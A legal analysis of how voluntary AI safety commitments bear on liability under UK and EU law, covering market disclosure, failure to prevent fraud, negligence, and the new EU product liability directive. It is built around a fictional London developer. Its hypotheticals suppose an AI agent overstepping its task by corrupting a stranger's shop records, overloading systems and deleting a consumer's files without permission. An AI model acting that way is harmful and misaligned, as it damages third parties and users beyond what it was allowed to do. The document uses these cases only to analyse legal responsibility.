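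A company must also disclose inside information promptly, but only if it sought or approved trading of its securities on a European venue. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to have a significant effect on the price of those securities. One missing test would rarely qualify, but it might if it could lead the Commission to withdraw the company's main model from the market. A company may sometimes delay disclosure to protect its legitimate interests. Since June 2026, EU law has not allowed delay if the information contradicts the company's latest public statement on the subject. UK law instead forbids delay that is likely to mislead the public. Under either rule, a company that still advertised independent testing would struggle to justify keeping the missing test secret.

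Prospectus liability matters most when a company first sells shares to the public. Retail investors in France, Germany and other European countries could apply for Anthropic's shares through their brokers, according to Euronews' *Anthropic’s IPO price is due today. What should investors know?* (2026). An offer of this size in the EU normally requires a prospectus approved by a national authority, and each member state sets its own rules on compensation for errors in it. In Germany, a company avoids liability if it proves that it did not know about the error and was not grossly negligent.

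UK law also lets investors claim compensation for misleading prospectuses, but for certain forward-looking statements they must prove that the person responsible knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. Since January 2026, companies have been able to offer shares to the UK public without a prospectus if they use a regulated platform. Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that Anthropic appointed the investment platform RetailBook to reach UK investors. If there was no UK prospectus, those investors cannot bring a prospectus claim and would have to consider a claim for misrepresentation or under American law.

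Companies have reason to describe their safety plans cautiously in prospectuses. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down development only if the rest of the industry did too. If he is right, investors would have little basis to complain later that Anthropic had failed to slow down alone.

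Such warnings do not excuse false statements about the past. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policy or commercial terms. Anyone with access to its records could check that figure.

### Failure to prevent fraud

Under the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if someone working for it commits fraud for its benefit and the organisation lacked reasonable procedures to prevent this. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine. It can apply to foreign companies if part of the fraud took place in the UK or the intended gain or loss was there.

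Suppose a sales manager at the London developer told the bank that an independent body had tested the new model, knowing that this was untrue. The prosecution would have to prove that:

1. the developer met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million;
2. the manager was an employee, agent or other person acting for the developer;
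3. the manager dishonestly made a statement that they knew was, or might be, untrue or misleading, and intended a financial gain or loss to result;
4. the manager intended the fraud to benefit the developer, or a customer to whom they provided services on its behalf.

The offence can apply even if the bank neither believed the statement nor lost money, and even if no director knew about it. It can therefore cover cases that fall outside Schedule 10A because only junior staff knew the truth. If a senior manager committed the fraud while acting within their authority, the developer could also be guilty of the fraud itself, and good procedures would not be a defence to that charge.

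A developer that promised outside testing and meant to do it would not commit fraud by later breaking the promise. Some lies about safety would not be fraud either. For example, a researcher who invented a test result only to impress colleagues at a conference would probably not have intended anyone to gain or lose money, as fraud requires.

The developer would have a defence to the failure-to-prevent offence if it proved that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. A rule that someone with access to the test records must approve every safety claim before publication would help, but only if the sales staff followed it.

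The EU has no general equivalent. Germany does not hold companies criminally liable, but it can fine a company if its managers failed to supervise staff properly and proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much harder.

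## Negligence and other fault-based claims

The stranger whose computer system the agent disrupted has no contract with the fictional London developer, so in England their main claim would be negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care, and that this caused them a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates.

A voluntary commitment could help a claimant who had no prior dealings with the developer to show that it owed them a duty of care, or how careful it should have been. English courts regularly use codes of practice to decide how careful a defendant should have been, but they are much less likely to hold that a public promise created a duty towards someone who did not know about it.

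The fullest guidance on AI is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts. However, they have decided few cases about harm from AI, and a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expects the statement to be highly influential.

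### When a developer owes a duty of care

English law has no general test for when one person owes another a duty of care. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court said that courts should follow precedent where it settles the matter, as it does for drivers and other road users. In a new kind of case, they should develop the law incrementally from the closest existing cases and consider whether a duty would be just and reasonable. A claim by a stranger harmed by an AI agent would probably be a new kind of case.

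Mrs Robinson, aged 76, was walking along a shopping street when two police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer. The three men knocked into her and fell on top of her. She won because the officers had created the danger by attempting the arrest there. If they had merely failed to protect her from a criminal, they would normally have owed her no duty unless they had assumed responsibility for her safety. The suspect's decision to resist did not excuse the police, because they should have guarded against that very risk.

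The stranger should therefore argue that the developer did something harmful by releasing an agent that interfered with other people's computers. This argument is stronger than claiming that the developer failed to help by not arranging a test, and it does not depend on any promise. The taskforce's statement supports this argument. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

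If a criminal misuses the model, however, the taskforce thinks that the developer is unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a company involved in selling a ship for scrap had created a source of danger, because it knew of the hazardous conditions in the Bangladeshi yards where workers would probably break the ship up.

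### Assuming responsibility

A company can also take on a duty voluntarily. The modern law comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which a bank gave a favourable reference for a customer who then failed to pay. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement can make the speaker liable to someone who reasonably relies on it, but the bank escaped liability because it had given the reference "without responsibility". This rule is of little use to the stranger, who did not rely on the safety framework.

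Conduct may show an assumption of responsibility more convincingly than a statement. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce believes that a developer of an AI application may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. The taskforce cites *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that software developers owed duties to cryptocurrency owners because the developers controlled and updated the code. The case is weak support because it concerned fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty, and the court did not decide whether the developers owed them.

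A developer would be unwise to withhold updates to avoid liability, because leaving a known fault unfixed makes harm more likely and could itself be negligent if the developer turned out to owe a duty of care anyway.

### What parent companies say about their subsidiaries

Two Supreme Court cases give published statements a larger role. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. A parent can owe a duty to its subsidiary's neighbours if it supervises the harmful activity, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary. The court added that a parent may be responsible if it claims in published materials that it supervises and controls its subsidiaries, "even if it does not in fact do so". Its failure to act could then be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". *Parent Companies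 can have a Duty of Care* (2019) calls this passage crucial. Vedanta had asserted responsibility in its publications for environmental standards at its subsidiaries.

The court took the same approach in *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021), a claim over oil leaks brought by some 42,500 Nigerians, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary. It also emphasised internal company documents, as ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* explains. The Court of Appeal had been wrong to reject the claim before the claimants could see what those documents might reveal.

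Neither decision found a parent company liable. *Case Comment* (Sheridan, Burgess and Swithinbank, 2019) describes *Vedanta* as a procedural dispute over whether the English courts could hear the claim, so the villagers only needed an arguable case. Shell is still contesting claims by Nigerian communities over oil spills. According to Law360's *Shell Blames Nigerian Oil Spills On Criminal Theft Gangs*, Shell argues that the communities cannot use alleged systemic failings to hold it liable for damage largely caused by criminal gangs stealing oil.

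### From a mining group to an AI developer

*Vedanta* helps the stranger in one respect, because the villagers did not have to show that they had read Vedanta's reports. The court treated the reports as evidence of the responsibilities the company had taken on. The London developer's safety framework could be used the same way, even though the stranger had never heard of it.

The comparison is also weaker because a mine's neighbours are a limited group whom the parent company can identify, whereas an AI agent on the internet could affect almost anyone. A&O Shearman notes that English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class. Vedanta had also claimed to control how its subsidiaries operated, but a developer that promises to have its models tested does not claim to control what customers do with them.

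How the developer supplies the model matters here. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and says it monitors use and blocks dangerous activity has claimed control much as Vedanta did. But a developer that has published the model's weights for anyone to download cannot supervise what people do with their copies.

A more recent case points against basing a duty on the promise alone. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), officers left an icy road and took their warning sign with them, and a driver died in a collision soon afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the police owed him no duty because they had not made the road more dangerous than they found it. Similarly, a developer that breaks a promise to test a model leaves a stranger who never relied on that promise no worse off than if it had promised nothing. Releasing the model may have left the stranger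 worse off, but the claim would then rest on the release rather than the broken promise. A court would therefore probably treat the safety framework only as supporting evidence of a duty.

### How courts use codes of practice

Once a duty exists, the court asks what a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have done. A code of practice can be strong evidence of this, but it is not conclusive. In *Ward v Ritz Hotel* (1992), a guest fell over a balcony balustrade that was lower than a British Standard recommended. The hotel was not legally required to follow the standard, but the Court of Appeal relied on it in finding the hotel negligent.

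*Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) is the classic statement of how knowledge affects the standard of care. Mr Stokes died of cancer after years of working in clothes soaked with mineral oil. The factory's doctor knew of the risk but had not arranged regular examinations or warned the workers properly. The judge said an employer may generally follow a recognised practice unless common sense or new knowledge shows it is clearly bad. The employer must keep reasonably up to date, and if it knows more than average about a risk, it may have to take more than the usual precautions.

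The Supreme Court applied these principles in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), in which knitting workers claimed for hearing loss. A government code of 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over eight hours. Mrs Baker had lost some of her hearing at levels between 85 and 90 decibels. By three votes to two, the court held that average employers could rely on the code until 1988, when a proposed European directive with a lower limit became generally known. It allowed them two more years to introduce protective measures.

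Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, two larger employers, had understood the risk earlier, so the same two years ran from an earlier date:

| Employers | When they knew, or should have known, that the code's limit was inadequate | Potentially liable from |
|---|---|---|
| Average employers, including Mrs Baker's | 1988 | 1 January 1990 |
| Courtaulds and Pretty Polly | Beginning of 1983 | Beginning of 1985 |

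Mrs Baker lost because her exposure ended in 1989, before average employers became liable. According to Old Square Chambers, the larger employers' knowledge came from their greater resources, their research and the discussion of the European proposals. The justices disagreed about how to treat this knowledge. Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, would not have distinguished between large and average employers, while the two dissenting justices thought all employers should have acted in the 1970s. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* points out that all five justices still accepted the test in *Stokes*.

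### What this means for a company that signs

Following a recognised code can protect a developer. The Supreme Court described the 1972 code as "official and clear guidance", and the GPAI Code could reasonably be described the same way because the European Commission has assessed it as adequate. Although the GPAI Code is not British guidance, an English court could consider it, especially if the developer sells the same model in the EU. The Seoul commitments offer much less protection, because a company cannot prove it was careful just by meeting a limit it chose for itself.

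The protection lasts only while the code remains a reasonable guide. Average employers lost it in *Baker* once newer information was widely available, although the 1972 code had not changed. AI developers may have to react much faster. Employers needed time to measure noise, obtain ear protection and persuade people to wear it, but a developer can often restrict a model within hours, so a court is unlikely to give it two years.

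A company that conscientiously keeps the Seoul commitments will also produce the records that a claimant needs to prove what the company knew. If the London developer had recorded that an agent might break into other people's systems, it would struggle to argue that such an event was unforeseeable or to rely on a code that did not cover the risk. Withdrawing its signature would not help, because the company would still know about the risk.

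A company's safety framework, unlike an industry code, shows only what that company decided to do. Breaking it is not automatically negligent, since a company may promise more care than the law requires. But the promise makes some defences difficult. The London developer told the public that an independent body would test every model, so it could not easily claim that such tests were impractical or that nobody thought them useful.

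### The Compensation Act

Under section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, a court in England and Wales deciding whether a defendant should have taken a precaution may consider whether requiring it would prevent or limit a desirable activity, or discourage people from carrying it out. A developer could argue in its defence that compulsory outside testing would delay useful models, or that small companies could not afford it.

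The Act allows the court to consider this factor but does not require it to give it any particular weight, and judges already weighed the social value of an activity before 2006. The argument would be strongest for a small developer that had never promised external tests and had a sensible alternative. It would be weak for the London developer, which presumably thought when it made the promise that it could test every model and stay in business.

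The Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 requires courts to consider whether the defendant took a "predominantly responsible approach" to protecting others. Signing a code and following most of it might help to show this, but the court could still find the defendant negligent for skipping a crucial test.

### Would the test have made a difference?

Even if skipping the test was negligent, the stranger must show that it caused the loss. They must prove that the test would probably have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed or withheld the model. The developer cannot defeat the claim by saying that it would have ignored a bad result, if doing so would also have been negligent. The House of Lords established this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a doctor who failed to attend a patient.

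If the developer has kept the version of the AI system it released, experts can run a test the developer omitted, even years later. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce expects such experiments, including simulations with different inputs or safeguards, to help with proof. If the developer did not keep the relevant records, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

English courts sometimes accept proof that the defendant materially increased the risk of harm as enough to establish causation. The House of Lords did so in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), because scientists could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer. Courts have not extended this exception beyond personal injury, so a claimant with another kind of loss probably cannot rely on it.

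### Purely financial loss

A claim that meets every other requirement can still fail because of the type of loss. English law generally does not compensate a stranger for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports the taskforce's draft view that liability for such loss generally depends on a "special relationship" in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other.

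*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) illustrates the limit on recovering financial loss in negligence. A contractor cut a power cable, which stopped work at a metal factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on four further batches that it could not melt while the power was off.

The difficulty for victims of AI agents is showing that corrupted data counts as damaged property. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), a criminal case about a hacker, the Court of Appeal held that altering data on a disk can damage the disk itself. A claimant could rely on this reasoning in negligence, but whether it applies there is not settled. An agent that only overloads a system, without changing its data or equipment, probably causes pure economic loss.

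### Fault liability in the EU

The EU has no single law of negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain and, in some cases, required courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so fault liability still depends on each member state's law.

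The directive would have given voluntary commitments little legal effect anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) quotes the directive's definition of a duty of care as a standard of conduct "set by national or Union law". A company that broke only the Seoul commitments would not have breached such a standard.

National laws differ most on whether a claimant must establish a duty and whether they can recover purely financial loss:

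| Country | What the claimant must show besides fault, causation and loss | Purely financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| England | A duty of care owed to the claimant | Rarely recoverable by a stranger |
| France | No separate duty | Recoverable if it is certain and results directly from the fault |
| Germany | Injury to a protected right, such as property, or breach of a law meant to protect people like the claimant | Rarely recoverable without breach of a protective law |
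| Netherlands | That the rule broken was meant to protect against this kind of loss | Recoverable in principle |

A French claimant can therefore concentrate on whether the developer was careless. German courts require anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. They use technical standards as evidence of what those precautions are, but may require more than the standards do. Whether Article 55 of the AI Act is a "protective law" in the German sense is unsettled. If it is, a breach of Article 55 could support a claim for financial loss, but a breach of the GPAI Code alone could not.

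### The *Erika* and Total's voluntary inspections

The French litigation over the *Erika* shows how a voluntary precaution can create legal exposure. The tanker broke up off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil for the Total group, and the oil polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. Total did not own the ship, but it had a vetting procedure for inspecting tankers and deciding whether they were fit to carry its cargo. The law did not require this procedure.

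In September 2012, France's highest court upheld Total's conviction for pollution. The offence covered anyone who had power, in law or in fact, to control or direct the ship's management or operation. The courts found that vetting the ship gave Total this power and that Total had done the vetting carelessly. Total was fined €375,000.

The court also held Total liable to the victims. An international convention normally protects a ship's charterer from such claims, and the appeal judges had applied that protection to Total. France's highest court ruled that Total had lost the protection because its conduct was reckless.

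An AI developer that promises to check its business customers before giving them access to a powerful model could face a similar argument, but the analogy has limits. The French pollution law made control part of the offence, and no equivalent law covers AI agents. Total had also carried out its checks, though badly, whereas a developer that only announced checks would not have exercised the same power. That developer could still be liable for carelessness under the general French law of fault.

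### *Milieudefensie v Shell*

Dutch courts can use a non-binding text to decide what care a company owes, even if the company never signed it. In 2021, the District Court of The Hague ordered Shell to cut the net carbon emissions of its business and products by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. It based the order on the unwritten standard of care in Dutch civil law, which it interpreted using the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Shell had expressed support for the Principles, but the court said Shell's support did not matter because the Principles were so widely accepted.

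The Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026) reports that the court agreed Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage. About 90% of the emissions come from the use of products Shell sells. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* explains the court's concern that a cut by Shell might not reduce global emissions, because competitors could supply the same customers.

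The Court of Appeal saw no imminent breach of duty in Shell's own operations because the company had already set a voluntary target of halving emissions from those operations by 2030, compared with 2016, and was making progress. A company that sets a credible target and keeps to it may persuade a court that an order is unnecessary.

Milieudefensie (2026), the environmental group that brought the case, says that Shell "already has a duty" to reduce emissions, while Shell emphasises that the court rejected all of the group's claims. Both are right, because the court recognised the duty in its reasoning but made no order enforcing it.

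The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the court's Advocate General was expected to give an opinion between October 2026 and March 2027, and a judgment was expected in the second or third quarter of 2027. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) described the case as still pending in October 2026, so the 2024 judgment remains the latest ruling.

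The 2021 judgment is more worrying for AI companies because it gave more weight to a text's acceptance across society than to whether a company had signed it. On that approach, Meta's refusal to sign the GPAI Code would not stop a Dutch court from relying on it. However, the code has much less support than the UN Principles, and a court might reasonably consider it too new and contested to define unwritten law.

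Developers might also argue that if they had withheld a model, a competitor would have released a similar one. This might help them resist an order to stop developing AI, but it would not help against a claim for past damage, because the victim can identify the agent that caused it.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute. They explain that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not only by what is common in an industry. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo.

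Courts in England, France, Germany and the Netherlands can also find a company careless when it has followed the usual practice in its industry. Under the English case *Stokes*, an employer cannot defend a practice that new knowledge shows to be clearly bad merely because everyone else follows it.

A voluntary standard is better described as having "evidential weight" than "legal force". It can persuade a court that a precaution was reasonable, but the court may also decide that the standard requires too much or too little. The tugboat case shows that a company may be negligent despite following common practice, but it does not show that a company must follow a voluntary standard. An English claimant must also establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and a standard that describes good practice does not by itself create one.

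American scholars also start from a different regulatory position. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, to govern the most advanced AI models, largely because so little regulation applies in advance to their development and release. The UK is in a fairly similar position, but the EU has the AI Act.

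The two works also disagree about incentives. Kierans and colleagues believe that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. According to The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability can have "perverse" effects on the discovery of AI risks, which society depends on developers to find. *Baker* gives each side some support. A developer's record of finding a risk is good evidence of care if it acted on the risk, but evidence against it if it did nothing. In English law, a developer that doesn't look for risks can still be found negligent, because the court also considers what it ought to have known, but the claim can be harder to prove.

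### The stranger's claim

Suppose the stranger runs an online shop in Manchester. The agent corrupted the shop's customer records, which cost €30,000 to restore, and the shop lost €90,000 in sales while its system was down.

If the developer built and runs the agent, the shop has a good argument that the developer owed it a duty of care, because the developer released software that acts on other people's computers and interference with those computers was foreseeable. The shop can make this argument without the safety framework, but it could use the framework to show that the developer was aware of the risk.

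The argument is harder if the bank built the agent on the developer's model. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. The developer would say that it could not anticipate everything its customers might build, but this answer would be weak if it had marketed the model for agents that operate computers. The shop could also sue the bank, and a court could divide the cost between the bank and the developer.

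The signatures and the framework help establish the standard of care. By skipping the outside test, the developer broke its own promise and, unless an exception applied, breached the GPAI Code. Neither breach proves negligence, but together they make it difficult to argue that a careful company would have released the model without such a test, unless the developer's internal testing was equally thorough.

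The shop would still have to show that the test would probably have revealed the fault. If it showed this, the amount of damages would depend on whether the court classified the corrupted records as damaged property. If the court did, the shop could claim the full €120,000, provided the corruption caused the lost sales. Otherwise, the whole loss would be purely economic and the shop would probably recover nothing. If the shop had neglected its own security, the court could reduce its damages but not eliminate them.

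A shop in Paris would not have to prove a separate duty or show that its records count as property. A shop in Munich could rely on court decisions that treat deleting data from someone's storage device as damage to property. Both shops would still have to prove fault and causation. Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but it has other conditions, including limits on who can claim and for what kind of damage.

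## Product liability: defect, disclosure and defences

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for certain harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. A voluntary safety commitment can help show how safe people were entitled to expect the product to be, and the records a company keeps to honour it may be used as evidence in court. But a product is not defective just because the company broke a commitment, and keeping the commitment is not a defence.

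### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces rules from 1985 that do not mention software. It defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. They do not mention providers of general-purpose models, but a model is hard to describe as anything other than software. A developer whose model is part of another company's agent would therefore probably be the manufacturer of a component.

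The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a bank builds such software into a commercial agent, an injured person can sue the bank but not the volunteers who wrote the software.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, until a correction in May 2026 fixed this. Which rules apply depends on when the product was released, not when the harm occurred. If the fictional London developer released its model in November 2026 and the agent destroyed the consumer's files in March 2027, the 1985 rules would govern the claim.

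An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets another threshold, an update qualifies only if it increases the risk or creates a new hazard, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. A thorough assessment before release could therefore help a developer argue that a later update did not create a new product.

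Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives their progress with fewer than four months to go:

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
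| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the most advanced of the twelve with drafts and aimed to adopt their laws in the autumn.

A consumer cannot enforce a directive directly against a company if the member state has missed the deadline for putting it into national law. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the consumer may be able to claim compensation from the state. A consumer in Hungary therefore has clearer rights than one in a country that has missed the deadline.

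### How safe the public may expect an AI agent to be

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, so a claimant need not have read the manufacturer's safety promises, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the customer expected little.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. A promise on the page where customers subscribe to an agent is clearly part of the agent's presentation. A safety framework elsewhere on the website is less clearly part of it, but a court could still consider the framework because the directive's list of circumstances is not exhaustive. If most leading developers have made the same promise, a claimant could argue that the public is entitled to expect what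 they promised.

The subject of a promise matters more than where it appears. "Our agent asks before it deletes anything" describes how the product behaves, and an agent that deletes files without asking plainly falls short of it. "An independent body tests every model" describes how the company works. A model can be safe or dangerous whether or not it has been tested, so the London developer's broken promise is only indirect evidence of a defect. The same is true of breaking most of the Seoul commitments, because they concern assessments, thresholds and governance.

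Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a developer could not avoid liability by stating in its terms that agents sometimes make mistakes.

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University doubts that the usual test for defects suits AI. She argues that products with AI components exhibit "behavior", whereas the test looks for a static condition, such as a cracked pipe. The directive partly addresses this, because its recitals make a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour liable for the harm that behaviour causes. They do not settle how often an agent may go wrong before it counts as defective. The public can expect an agent not to delete files unrelated to the task, but probably cannot expect it never to misread an ambiguous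 instruction.

A court must also take account of a recall or other safety intervention, including one by the company itself. If a developer follows its safety framework and withdraws a model that has crossed a risk threshold, a claimant could cite the withdrawal as evidence, but it would not create a presumption that the model was defective. A court also cannot find a product defective solely because the company later released a better version. Without these limits, a company would have a reason to leave a dangerous model on the market.

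### Internal safety documents in court

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court can protect them, for example by restricting who may see a document or attend a hearing.

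A published safety framework makes such a request much easier to write. A claimant who does not know how a developer works may struggle to identify the right documents, but the London developer has told the public that it assesses risks, sets thresholds and commissions outside tests. The consumer's lawyer could therefore ask for the threshold assessment for the new model, the results of internal tests on deleting files, and the record of the decision to release the model without an outside test.

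The disclosure duty can extend beyond existing files. The recitals include documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying its evidence, and a court can require it to present technical material in a form that is easy to understand. Reed Smith reports that the Belgian government acknowledges that this goes beyond Belgium's current rules on producing documents.

According to Reed Smith, communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many EU member states, so a court there may order a company to disclose them. In England they are normally privileged if their main purpose is to give or obtain legal advice. An in-house lawyer's memo about the risks of skipping the test might therefore stay confidential in a London court but have to be disclosed in one of those member states. English courts already order extensive disclosure of unprivileged documents, including those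 that damage the case of the party holding them.

The developer could also ask the consumer to disclose their instructions to the agent, the permissions they gave it and any backups, provided the developer showed why it needed this evidence.

A developer that keeps few records has less to disclose, but it also gives up its best means of defending itself, particularly once a court has presumed a defect. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the London developer does not breach it by failing to produce a test report that never existed.

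### When a court presumes a defect

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the risk of the damage that the claimant suffered;
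- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must also presume causation.

Another presumption applies in technically complex cases if proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because member states generally cannot depart from its level of protection.

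A broken voluntary commitment does not trigger any of these presumptions. The recitals illustrate this with logging. A court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to log its operation and the product cannot do so. If only a voluntary code recommends logging, the claimant has to persuade the court that the lack of it made the product less safe than the public could expect.

The defences are equally unhelpful to a company that has kept its commitments. Article 11 protects a manufacturer only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. If a statute required every agent to store its log in a particular place, and doing so overwrote the user's files, the developer would have a defence because it could not lawfully have designed the agent differently. The developer would not have this defence if the instruction came from the GPAI Code, because the AI Act allows providers to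 comply by other means.

| | Mandatory product safety requirement | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The product falls short of it | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of damage | No presumption, though the court may consider the breach as evidence |
| The product meets it | Useful evidence for the company, but the product may still be defective | Usually weaker evidence for the company |
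| Meeting it causes the defect | A defence | No defence |

A manufacturer can rebut every presumption. A company that has carried out its commitments is better placed to do so than one that only signed them, because it can produce test results, incident logs and risk assessments to show that the agent was working properly or that something else destroyed the files.

### Are the AI Act's duties for models safety requirements?

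Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act are mandatory. A breach could lead directly to a presumption of defect if they are also "mandatory product safety requirements", a term the directive does not define. No court has decided whether they are, and there are respectable arguments on both sides.

On the broad view, the AI Act is product safety legislation because it regulates what companies may place on the market and lists the protection of health and safety among its aims. Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, which by definition can include risks to public health and safety, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The directive expressly includes safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements among those a court must consider when assessing whether a product is defective. It would also be odd for courts to disregard safety rules only when the product is one of the most capable models.

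The narrow view relies on the wording of the presumption, which applies when "the product" does not comply. The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to be accurate and robust, which are properties of the product. Articles 53 and 55 instead require the provider to document, evaluate and report. A provider can neglect these duties and still have a safe model. High-risk systems also carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its safety rules, whereas general-purpose models do not.

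The narrow view seems right for most of Article 53, since a missing copyright policy has nothing to do with safety. The broad view is more persuasive for the duties in Article 55 to reduce risks and keep a model secure. A claimant would still have to show that the duty was meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. Article 55 is aimed at large-scale harm, so it could help the victims of a cyberattack that spread across Europe, but probably not one consumer whose AI agent deleted the wrong folder.

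A claimant cannot avoid this problem by relying on a breach of the GPAI Code, because they would first have to prove that the same conduct also breached the Act. A Commission decision fining the developer for breaching Article 55 would be strong evidence of that.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 also protects a manufacturer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect (the "development risk defence"). The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a developer's failure to read the research is no defence.

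Published risk assessments weaken the whole industry's defence that a fault could not have been discovered. Under commitment VII of the Seoul text, signatories publish how they assess and manage severe risks. If one of them reports that its agents sometimes delete files without permission and explains how it found out, every other developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the same fault. This includes companies that never signed anything, because the knowledge is available to them too.

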